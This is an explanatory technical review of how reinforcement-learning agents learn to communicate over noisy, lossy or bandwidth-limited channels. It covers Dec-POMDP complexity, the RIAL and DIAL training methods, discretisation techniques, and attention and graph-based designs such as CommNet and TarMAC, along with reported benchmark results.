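# Learned communication between reinforcement-learning agents under noise, interference and limited bandwidth

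## Why agents with different views need to send messages

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more. When several such programs, or agents, work as a team, each usually sees only part of the situation, but a radio link or other channel can let them share what they see. In learned communication, the designers supply the channel and the reward, and the agents learn through training what to send and how to respond to what they receive.

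In *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021) built a team of five small robots that need to exchange messages. The robots start in a cross-shaped formation on one side of a wall, and must pass through a narrow gap and re-form on the other side as fast as they can without colliding. Each robot knows its own position and goal but cannot see the other four. Two robots that head for the gap at the same moment may well collide unless at least one of them receives a message that the other is coming.

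### The model

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action. At each time step $t$ the team acts and receives a reward $r_t$. Training aims to raise the return, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Many methods work through a value function or Q-function, $Q(s,a)$: the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy from then on. In a fully cooperative team all members receive the same reward, so no agent gains by pushing ahead at another's expense. (The five robots depart from this a little. Each trained on its own reward, for progress towards its goal and against collisions.)

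*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000; online copy dated 2013) presented the standard model of such a team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). A Dec-POMDP has a set of states $s$ and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions $a_i$ and a set of observations $o_i$. Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ give the next state, a single function $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ gives the team's reward, and observation probabilities $O(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_n, s')$ determine what each agent sees. In the robot example, the state is the positions, velocities and goals of all five robots, and an observation is the part of the state that one robot sees.

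Because one observation rarely settles what the state is, an agent does better to act on its whole history of observations and actions, written $\tau_i$. Messages add a step before the action. In the form that Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, use, each agent first computes a message from its history and then chooses an action from its history and the messages it has received:

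$$m_i = \mu_i(\tau_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(\,\cdot \mid \tau_i, \{m_j\}_{j \neq i}).$$

These two steps can happen in this order only if messages arrive before the receiver has to act. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), each agent instead acts on the messages its teammates sent one time step earlier.

Without messages, finding the best joint policy for two or more agents with different views is extremely hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete and can be solved in exponential time. If that agent sees the whole state, it can find its best policy in polynomial time. *An Introduction to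 Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) estimates that an agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations has roughly $|A|^{|O|^H}$ possible policies over $H$ steps. With two actions, two observations and five steps, each agent has $2^{32}$ policies, or about four billion, and two agents have $2^{64}$ pairs of policies.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues also shows that the difficulty comes from each agent not knowing which square the other has been shown. The environment picks two squares on a large grid and reveals one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules for a valid tiling of the grid. To be sure of losing nothing, the agents must agree in advance on one valid tiling of the entire grid, which is hard to find. If they could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles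 that fit.

### What perfect communication would give

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, originally from 2002) shows that, under certain conditions, no communication policy beats sending every observation to every agent at every step. Messages must arrive instantly and unaltered, carry no penalty, and have room for an agent's entire observation. The agents must also forget nothing and all know that messages work this way.

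Full disclosure does at least as well as any other scheme, including those in which agents stay silent, summarize or even lie. An agent that has received all the observations can calculate what each teammate would have sent under the other scheme, and can therefore act exactly as it would have acted under that scheme.

Once all the agents hold the same pooled history, the team is equivalent to a single decision-maker that receives every observation and chooses every action. The problem goes from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for one agent with a partial view. If the pooled observations determine the state, as the five robots' positions, velocities and goals do in simulation, the problem becomes P-complete. Pynadath and Tambe also found that messages make no difference when every agent already sees the whole state or when no agent sees anything.

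When messages carry a penalty and each agent sees only part of the state, the general problem is NEXP-complete again. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (originally 2004), examined what an agent should send in this case. In their example, two robots on a grid want to meet as soon as possible but cannot see each other. If every message carries the same penalty, and the two observations together determine the state, a robot that sends anything should send its full coordinates. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, one coordinate may be enough, or the distance to a landmark both robots know. A limit on bandwidth therefore changes what agents should send as well as how often they should send it.

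A team that pools all its observations sets an upper limit on the return achievable with a worse channel, because an agent that has everyone's observations can always ignore or scramble some of them. Each fault in a channel can be thought of as a subtraction from this limit. This reasoning applies to the best achievable return, not necessarily to the return that training reaches. Pooling also takes a lot of computation, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Five robots with five possible moves each have 3,125 joint moves to compare at every step.

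### What a real channel takes away

Most methods for learned communication still assume near-ideal conditions, in which messages of any length arrive immediately and intact, according to the survey *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Engineers describe a less ideal channel as a probability distribution $P(\hat m \mid m)$ over the received message $\hat m$, given the sent message $m$. The simplest example is the binary symmetric channel, which carries one bit (a 0 or 1) at a time and flips it with a fixed probability $p$.

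In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that every such channel has a capacity, the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit with as small a chance of error as it likes. For the binary symmetric channel the capacity is $1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, or about 0.53 bits when one bit in ten flips. For a channel that carries real numbers and adds Gaussian noise to them, it is $\tfrac12 \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$, where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is signal power divided by noise power. Each use carries at most half a bit at a ratio of 1 (0 decibels) and two bits at a ratio of 15. Senders are guaranteed these rates only if they encode long blocks of symbols together. A robot one metre from the gap has no time for a long block, so it has to send short, urgent messages at a rate some way below capacity.

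Computer networks group bits into packets, each with an address and usually an error check. The network delivers each packet whole or drops it.

Five things can go wrong with a message on its way, and the five robots could meet all of them.

- Noise is random alteration that has nothing to do with what other agents send. Heat in the receiver's electronics turns a 0 into a 1, and "waiting" becomes "moving".
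- Interference is damage from other transmissions. On the Wi-Fi link between the robots, two that transmit at the same moment destroy both packets, as Blumenkamp and colleagues explain.
- Loss means that the message never arrives. A robot broadcasts its position once, a teammate misses the packet, and the Wi-Fi hardware does not resend broadcasts.
- Delay means that it arrives late. For these robots the tolerable limit was about 50 milliseconds, after which a message risked missing the round of decisions it was for.
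- Tampering is deliberate. An attacker replaces "I am in the gap" with "the gap is clear".

The literature does not always distinguish these terms. Liu and colleagues, for instance, describe an experiment whose "external interference" is random Gaussian noise. In practice, one fault can also cause others, since hardware that resends a lost packet delays that message and adds traffic that may collide with other messages. "Limited bandwidth" can also refer to two different problems. Canesse and colleagues distinguish contention, where too many agents try to use the channel at once, from a limit on how much data the channel can carry. Sending fewer messages eases both problems, while sending smaller ones mainly helps with the second.

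### Why a protocol is hard to discover

Even over a perfect channel, agents that start without a shared code have to find one, and reward gives them little guidance. Foerster and colleagues point out that a sender is rewarded for a useful message only if the receiver already interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it.

In a toy case, a sender sees which of two equally likely situations holds and transmits a 0 or a 1. A receiver sees only that bit and chooses between two actions, one right for each situation. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The sender and receiver each have four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs always earn the reward, two never do, and the other twelve earn it half the time. Suppose the sender always transmits the same bit and the receiver ignores it. Their average reward is one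 half, and they can raise it only by changing their rules together. If only the sender changes, the receiver still ignores the bit. If only the receiver changes, the bit still carries no information about the situation. With four situations, four messages and four actions, only 24 of the 65,536 pairs of rules always earn the reward.

Learning at the same time brings a further problem, called non-stationarity. If each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, that environment keeps changing as the teammates learn. A receiver that has just learned what a 1 means may find that the sender now uses it differently. Records of past experience also become outdated, and Foerster and colleagues found it essential to switch off experience replay, the usual practice of training on stored episodes. *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* (Zhu, Dastani and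 Wang, 2024) reports that researchers regard communication as a remedy for non-stationarity, because agents that share information can take better account of one another. That is reasonable once a protocol exists, but while the agents are still learning one, changes in the protocol add to the non-stationarity.

The usual approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state, every agent's actions and the internals of every network. Often a central critic, a value function $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, evaluates each agent's action given the others' actions. After training, the critic is discarded, and each agent acts on its own history and the messages it receives. Amato traces the idea to the team decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s and notes that nobody has formally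 defined it, but it remains the dominant approach to cooperative problems, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms. It suits communication because an algorithm with access to both ends of the channel can adjust the sender and the receiver together.

It has two drawbacks. It requires a separate training phase, which agents that must learn on the job do not get. It also makes it easy to train agents over a channel that exists only in the simulator, and agents that learn a protocol over a perfect channel have no chance during training to adapt it to a bad one.

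### Codes before deep learning

Researchers trained agents to invent codes well before they used large neural networks to do it. Much of the early work used predator–prey or pursuit tasks, in which several hunters must coordinate to catch a target. Jim and Giles evolved codes for such a task with genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the better-scoring members of a population, and used a carefully designed score to speed up the evolution. Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein combined reinforcement learning with Bayesian filtering, so that agents revised their beliefs about the meaning of a partner's messages as they worked on the task. In a longer treatment, *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment* (2006), they studied the coordination failures that result when agents misread one another. In *Learning of communication codes in multi-agent reinforcement learning problem*,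 Kasai, Tenmoto and Kamiya approached the pursuit task with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of situation and action.

*The Size of Message Set Needed for the Optimal Communication Policy*, an early paper by Kasai, Kobayashi and Shinohara, describes a puzzle in which two agents in separate corridors must each walk to a button, stand on the buttons at the same moment, and walk back. Neither agent can see the other or the state of the buttons, and neither has any memory, so an agent halfway along its corridor cannot tell whether it is going out or coming back. Two different messages are enough for a perfect solution. Both agents send 1 until they reach the buttons and 2 from then on. An agent in mid-corridor that receives a 2 heads back, using the other agent's message in place of the memory it lacks.

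Two messages suffice there, but Kasai, Kobayashi and Shinohara found experimentally that agents can learn better when they have more messages than the task needs. The toy case above suggests one reason. One in eight pairs of rules always succeeds with two possible messages, compared with one in six with three. A channel just wide enough for a good code may therefore be too narrow for agents to find that code easily, which matters for any attempt to save bandwidth.

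All these tasks were small. A table of values grows with every new situation, and evolutionary search becomes impractical when a policy has many parameters. In 2016 Foerster and colleagues replaced the tables with recurrent neural networks, which could handle long sequences and raw images. They proposed two training methods, RIAL and DIAL. RIAL treats a message as one more action to learn from reward, while DIAL passes error signals back through the channel from receiver to sender.

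## How agents learn what to send

In RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), a sender learns which messages help from the team's reward alone. DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) adds feedback from the receiver, as do most methods in use today.

### RIAL: messages as actions

RIAL extends deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-function. After each step, training compares the estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference:

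$$L = \big(r_t + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(o_{t+1}, u') - Q(o_t, u_t)\big)^2.$$

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error. It is positive when an action turns out better than expected. In the version that Foerster and colleagues built, each agent repeats the same cycle at every time step:

1. Its network reads the current observation, the messages teammates sent one step earlier, the agent's own last action and message, and an internal memory of previous steps.
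2. The network produces one Q-value for each possible action and, separately, one for each possible message.
3. The agent takes the highest-valued action and sends the highest-valued message, but with a probability of 5% it picks at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
4. Training uses the reward to update both sets of Q-values by the formula above.

Valuing moves and messages separately makes the network smaller. An agent with five moves and sixteen messages needs 21 outputs instead of the 80 needed to value every pair. However, the network cannot represent that a particular move is useful only with a particular message. RIAL also does not use experience replay.

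RIAL comes in two versions. In one, every agent trains its own network and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In the other, all agents run copies of a single network, which also receives each agent's index number as an input. The agents can still behave differently because each has its own observations and memory. Sharing the network reduces the number of weights to learn, and the agents don't have to arrive at the same code independently.

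### DIAL: passing the error back

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the error. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates these gradients, and training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In RIAL, this calculation stops at the boundary of each agent because the agent chooses between separate symbols. A tiny change to a weight almost always leaves the chosen symbol the same, so the choice provides no gradient for training.

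DIAL removes this barrier during training by letting the sender transmit a real number, $m$, straight into the receiver's network. The two networks then behave as one large network, and the chain rule gives the effect of the sender's weights $\theta$ on the receiver's error:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{receiver}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{receiver}}}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

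The factor $\partial L_{\text{receiver}}/\partial m$ shows whether a larger or smaller number would have lowered the receiver's loss, and by how much. RIAL's TD error is less informative because it concerns only the message sent and does not show which message would have been better.

A message may affect what the receiver sends next, which affects a third agent's choice, and so on until a reward arrives. DIAL adds up all these effects over time, so a message can get credit for a reward several steps later.

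In DIAL, the sender's network outputs Q-values only for actions. It outputs messages directly, as the raw numbers to transmit. With one number per bit, a vocabulary of 1,024 messages needs ten outputs, compared with 1,024 in RIAL. After training, the agents send only bits, and no gradients pass between them.

### A game in which the reward cancels out

In an appendix, Foerster and colleagues use a very small game to explain why this extra feedback matters. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s_1$ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees another random bit $s_2$ and the message, and chooses an action $a_2$, which is 1 or 2. The reward is

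$$r = (-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2},$$

or +1 when the three numbers add up to an even number and −1 when they add up to an odd one. If agent 2 knew $s_1$, it could earn +1 every time. Before any code exists, it picks each action half the time, whatever the message. The table lists the four equally likely cases for each value of $s_1$. The slopes are invented for illustration; the other columns follow from the formula.

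| $s_2$ | $a_2$ | Reward if $s_1=0$ | Reward if $s_1=1$ | Slope $g$ of agent 2's Q-value with respect to $m$ | Push on $m$ if $s_1=0$ | Push on $m$ if $s_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Under RIAL, agent 1 learns from the reward columns. For either value of $s_1$, its reward averages zero whether it sends a 0 or a 1. Q-values of zero are therefore already correct for both messages, and the expected TD error is $0 - 0 = 0$. Single episodes still produce errors of +1 or −1, but these cancel over a batch and leave only random drift. Agent 1 gets no learning signal favoring either message, so the message carries no information and agent 2 gains nothing by using it.

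Under DIAL, agent 1 learns from the last two columns of the table. Agent 2's error in each case is the gap between its Q-value (about zero at the start) and the reward. To shrink that gap, training moves $m$ by an amount proportional to $r \times g$, where $g = \partial Q/\partial m$. Because $g$ depends on what agent 2 saw and did, the positive and negative rewards carry different weights and no longer cancel. In the table, training raises the number agent 1 sends for $s_1 = 0$ and lowers the number it sends for $s_1 = 1$. Once the two numbers differ, agent 2 can use the message to infer $s_1$.

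The gradient would be zero only if the slopes satisfied $g(0,1) + g(1,2) = g(0,2) + g(1,1)$. A network that just added separate contributions from $s_2$, $m$ and $a_2$ would meet that condition and learn nothing here, but a network with several layers mixes its inputs and would meet it only by coincidence.

### The switch riddle and the digit games

The original 2016 experiments remain the clearest direct comparison of the two methods, though their tasks are small by current standards.

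In the switch riddle, a warden picks one of $n$ prisoners at random each day and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, may flip it, and may announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. A correct announcement earns 1, a false one −1, and silence 0. The switch is a one-bit message that only the next visitor can read. Foerster and colleagues limited the game to $4n-6$ days, or six days for three prisoners and ten for four. In the ten-day game, each prisoner has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible policies.

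With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found the best policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without a shared network, and DIAL with a shared network was the fastest. It learned to use the two positions of the switch to show whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. That is all anyone who enters after the second day needs to know, since a third prisoner would have ended the game. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network again did best. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared one, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

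Both digit games use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the colour-digit game, each of two agents sees a digit in red or green, sends one bit, and then chooses between two actions. An agent can use its bit to tell its partner either the digit's colour or whether the digit is odd or even, and the reward for using the odd–even information is twice as large. DIAL did far better than RIAL, which switched between poor codes. Foerster and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, which has the same cancelling structure as in the small game above.

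In the multi-step game, each agent receives one bit from its partner at each of the first four steps and must name the partner's digit at the fifth. Distinguishing ten digits takes four bits, so the agents need all of them. DIAL with a shared network learned a complete binary code for the digits. RIAL failed to learn. It had to discover by trial and error a sequence of four bits whose value became clear only at the end, whereas DIAL's gradients passed back through all the steps.

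DIAL has since been used as a component of larger systems. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) tests it on two agents in separate rooms who can communicate only from working phone booths, which they must first find. One agent knows which of two exits is correct, and the other must choose between them. Agents that learned to find the booths and then trained with DIAL did much better than chance. Without DIAL, they did no better than guessing, with an average reward of 0.25. The same happened without the training that led them to the booths, because better feedback about messages can't help agents that never reach a booth to send them.

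### Turning real numbers into bits

DIAL trains with real numbers, but the task allows only bits, so the agents have to learn messages that survive the change. Foerster and colleagues' solution is a small function at the mouth of the channel. During training, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the raw message and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat m = \text{Logistic}(m + n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \text{Logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

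In use, it drops the noise and applies a threshold: the agent sends 1 if $m$ is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A raw message near zero sits on the steep part, where noise scatters the received value over most of the range, so the receiver learns little from it. Far from zero, the same noise barely changes the received value. With $\sigma = 2$, noise flips the sign of a raw message of 0.5 about 40% of the time, a message of 4 about 2% of the time, and a message of 6 about 0.1% of the time. The receiver makes fewer errors when noise changes the messages less, so the gradient pushes the sender towards a large positive value for one meaning and a large negative value for the other. Applying the threshold then changes very little.

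Without the noise, nothing pushes the messages apart, and in the switch riddle they stayed clustered around the middle. A sender can then use values as close as 0.50 and 0.52 to mean different things. The receiver can tell them apart in training, but the threshold removes the difference.

The amount of noise determines how much a single number can carry. The logistic curve climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 over a stretch of roughly ten units. If distinct messages need to be six standard deviations apart, then at $\sigma = 2$ they need twelve units, so there is room for one value at each end and nothing in between. (The appendix describes this rough estimate as "two bits". The fuller calculation that follows it finds two distinguishable values once the noise level passes about 2, which is one bit.)

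The amount of noise needed in training depends on the task. Foerster and colleagues shortened the multi-step digit game so that agents exchanged one bit instead of four, and trained them with $\sigma = 0.5$. When the agents switched to discrete bits after training, performance dropped to about 70% of its training level. One bit cannot identify ten digits, so the agents had learned to pack extra information into the real-valued message used in training. With four bits available, they had nothing to gain from this, and performance did not drop. This noise is added only during training. A later section covers the codes that agents learn for physically noisy channels.

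### Other ways to make messages discrete

Straight-through estimation, one of two alternatives from general deep learning, sends a true 0 or 1 even in training. During backpropagation, the algorithm treats the threshold as if it had passed its input through unchanged, with a slope of 1. The resulting gradient is approximate, but the receiver trains on real bits from the start.

Gumbel-softmax treats the bit as a random draw, in which the raw message $x$ sets the probability of a 1 at $\pi_1 = \text{Logistic}(x)$, with $\pi_0 = 1-\pi_1$. One can make such a draw by adding random numbers $g_1$ and $g_0$ from a Gumbel distribution to $\log \pi_1$ and $\log \pi_0$ and seeing which total is larger. Gumbel-softmax replaces this all-or-nothing comparison with a smooth one:

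$$\hat m = \frac{e^{(\log \pi_1 + g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log \pi_1 + g_1)/\tau} + e^{(\log \pi_0 + g_0)/\tau}}.$$

The result is close to 0 or 1 at a low temperature $\tau$ and close to 0.5 at a high one. Each noisy method also has a straight-through version, which sends a true bit and uses the smooth formula only for the gradient.

*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compares all five options in the same DIAL-style system on four tasks. In three of the tasks, each agent receives a number, broadcasts a message, and says whether everyone received the same number. The team scores one point for each correct answer, so guessing earns half the maximum. The small version has three agents and four possible numbers, and the large one has five agents and 256 possible numbers, which require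 eight bits. The third version has ten agents and two possible numbers, with a 50% chance that the channel flips a bit of the message. In the remaining task, a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to go to, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Average return at the end of training | Logistic noise (DIAL) | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | Logistic noise, straight-through | Gumbel-softmax, straight-through |
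|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number? Small (maximum 3) | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Same number? Large (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Same number? With flipped bits (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker and listener | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |

Plain straight-through estimation learned the large task fastest, coming close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations. The noisy methods only began to improve after 15,000 and needed more than 60,000 to reach their best. While raw messages are small, noise determines what the receiver gets, so the sender has to learn to make them larger before the agents can develop a code. On the channel that flipped bits, however, the straight-through agents did little better than guessing, while all the noisy methods learned codes that could withstand a flipped bit. Vanneste and colleagues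 suggest that training with noise explains this difference.

They recommend the original logistic noise or either of the combined methods for general use. The table gives weaker support for the straight-through version of logistic noise, which scored nearly as badly as plain straight-through estimation in the speaker–listener task, with scores that varied widely across only five runs.

Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020) give a more exact solution in *Communication learning via backpropagation in discrete channels with unknown noise*. The sender adds a random offset to its number before rounding, and the receiver, which knows the offset, subtracts it. If the number is 2.3 and the offset is 0.4, the sender rounds 2.7 to 3 and transmits it, and the receiver recovers 2.6. The error here is 0.3, but across random offsets it is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, whatever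 the original number was. The digital channel is then mathematically equivalent to a real-valued channel with added noise, and the gradient through it is correct on average. In two simulated multi-robot tasks, path finding and a joint search, agents using this method learned about as fast and performed about as well as they did with unlimited real-valued messages. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) extends the method with a penalty for longer messages, so that agents also learn how finely to round.

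Agents can learn what to send even when no gradient passes through the choice of symbol. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), agents send whichever symbol scores highest, which blocks the gradient. Each agent also feeds its own raw symbol scores into its own choice of action, so the part of the network that composes messages still receives a training signal. In two of three tasks, the best discrete codes performed nearly as well as real-valued messages.

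### Averaging, attention and graphs

If agents are allowed to send real numbers both during and after training, their messages do not need to be made discrete. Much of the later research made this assumption and focused on how a receiver should combine many messages at once.

The model that started this line is CommNet, from Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. Each agent $j$ turns its observation into a vector $h_j$, its hidden state, and broadcasts it. Each agent then averages what it has received from the other $J-1$ agents and computes a new hidden state:

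$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}, \qquad h_j^{\text{new}} = f(h_j, c_j).$$

The agents may repeat this exchange several times before they act. Averaging works for any number of agents in any order, so agents can join or leave. But it also discards information about who sent each message, and a single urgent message gets only $1/(J-1)$ of the weight.

In one test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identity numbers. CommNet agents trained by reward pulled 94% of the maximum number of distinct levers, and agents without communication pulled 59%. Pulling levers at random would give about 67%, so the agents without communication were a weak baseline. In another test, cars had to cross a junction while seeing only the squares next to them. Using a recurrent network with long-term memory, CommNet had at least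 one collision in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 9.4% for cars without messages. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a version in which cars learned to send discrete symbols from reward alone, much as in RIAL. It failed in 8.4% of episodes, only slightly less often than cars without messages. On a simpler junction, discrete symbols cut failures from 15.8% to 1.1%. These figures agree with the RIAL results, but the symbols differed from CommNet's messages both in being discrete and in being learned from reward alone, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

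TarMAC replaces the plain average with a weighted one. In the design of Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, each message has two parts: a value $v_i$, which is the content, and a signature $k_i$, which describes the kind of agent it is meant for. Each receiver $j$ produces a query $q_j$, which describes what it needs to know. The better the query matches a signature, the more weight that message gets:

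$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_j \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the signature. This is the attention mechanism familiar from language models. Suppose one agent is passing a blue square and another is looking for blue. The signature can encode the colour and the value can encode the location, and nobody has to program either.

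Attention helps when agents need different information. In a search task, four agents all looking for red succeeded 89.5% of the time, whether they combined messages using attention or a plain average. When the agents had different targets, they succeeded 85.8% of the time with attention, 82.4% with a plain average and 69.1% without messages. At a hard set of junctions with up to twenty cars, Das and colleagues measured 74.1% success without messages, 78.9% with CommNet and 84.6% with TarMAC, which uses attention. A second round of messages before each action raised TarMAC's success rate to 97.1%, a larger gain than attention had brought, but it needs a channel fast enough for two exchanges per step.

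In "targeted" communication of this kind, every agent still broadcasts to all the others, and the targeting happens after the message arrives. The method therefore saves no transmissions.

Graph neural networks generalise both designs. Each agent is a node, and each link over which a message can travel is an edge. In one layer of the network, every agent collects messages from its neighbours $\mathcal N(i)$ and updates its own state:

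$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \psi\Big(h_i, \bigoplus_{j\in\mathcal N(i)} \phi(h_i,h_j,e_{ji})\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ builds a message from the two agents' states and any information $e_{ji}$ about the link, $\bigoplus$ combines the messages by a sum, an average or a maximum, and $\psi$ produces the new state. In CommNet, all agents are neighbours and $\bigoplus$ is an average. If the messages include attention weights and $\bigoplus$ is a sum, the result is close to TarMAC. With two layers, information can travel across two links, so an agent can learn about a teammate beyond its radio range, provided that neighbours exchange messages a second time. The five robots at the narrow gap run a policy of this type.

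*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) divides the main designs into those in which neighbours communicate directly and those in which all messages pass through a central "proxy" that builds the graph. Most of the proxy designs still need the proxy after training, along with a perfect connection to it from every agent, which a fleet of drones is unlikely to have. Of the eleven methods whose testing the survey tabulates, one was tested with a bandwidth limit, two with noisy messages and one with lost messages.

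### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Attention and graph networks are the most common designs in recent work, according to Wittner's (2026) review of 29 papers, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. He also found some renewed interest in agents that signal through their ordinary actions, but no design that was best for every problem. Attention, for instance, has to score every pair of agents, which takes a lot of computation in large teams.

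Two recent methods still train senders as DIAL does, by passing gradients back through the messages. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these gradients come from the receivers' policies and critics, and Gumbel-softmax is used to choose the communication links. The communication module in *HiComm* (2026) learns from the gradient of whichever actor-critic method it is used with, plus a term that favours informative messages.

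Other recent designs train messages for a second purpose besides raising the reward. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) adds a network that predicts each agent's next observation from its earlier observations and messages. The training objective adds the network's squared prediction error to the usual TD error, which penalises messages that carry no information about what agents see, even before any agent has learned to use them. This partly resolves the deadlock in which neither sender nor receiver has a reason to change.

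Pina and colleagues tested their method, MARC, on battles from the video game StarCraft, a predator–prey game and several other tasks. In the predator–prey game, agents were penalized for trying to catch prey alone. With the mildest penalty, TarMAC and a newer attention-based method, MASIA, both earned positive rewards. With the two harsher penalties, only MARC and the ten-year-old CommNet succeeded. Across all the tasks, CommNet and TarMAC each did well in some and failed in others. Pina and colleagues are not neutral judges of MARC's rivals, but an earlier paper, *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also reports that TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments. TarMAC improved when each message received its own independent weight. In the original version, the weights must add up to one, so an agent has to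 divide its full attention among the messages even when none of them is useful.

TarMAC is still a standard baseline. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with TarMAC and four methods from 2022 to 2024. Researchers therefore often test new methods against baselines that are several years old and whose results vary considerably between tasks.

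### When the channel has no gradient

Every gradient method needs a differentiable path from the receiver back to the sender during training. A simulator can provide one if its channel is a smooth formula, but a real radio link can't, because it has error checks, retransmissions and collisions. *Neural Communication Systems with Bandwidth-limited Channel* (2020), which concerns learned codes in general, suggests sending random data over the real channel and fitting a differentiable model to the output. Agents can then train on the model, although any errors in the model will affect the code they learn.

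Training directly on physical machines raises another difficulty, because the receiver has to send the gradient back to the sender. The gradient contains a real number for every component of the message, so a robot that sends one bit would need a much longer reply.

The alternative is to do what RIAL does and learn from reward alone. If a sender picks message $m$ with probability $\mu_\theta(m \mid \tau)$ given its history $\tau$, the gradient of the expected return $R$ is

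$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E[R] = \mathbb E\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \mu_\theta(m \mid \tau)\big].$$

Training raises the probability of messages that preceded high returns and lowers the probability of others. The channel may garble, delay or drop a message, but this affects the update only through the return, so training does not require a model of the channel. The receiver can still train by ordinary gradients, because those stay within its own network.

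The drawback is a much weaker signal, because the return also reflects every other agent's actions, and in the two-agent game above it averages to zero for every message. RIAL did well with three prisoners, but the weak signal became a problem with four prisoners and with the digits. One remedy is for the receiver to send back its own error, a single number that is more informative about the message than the team's reward. Vanneste and colleagues list two others from earlier research: an extra reward for messages that change what the receiver does, and counterfactual reasoning to learn the code directly.

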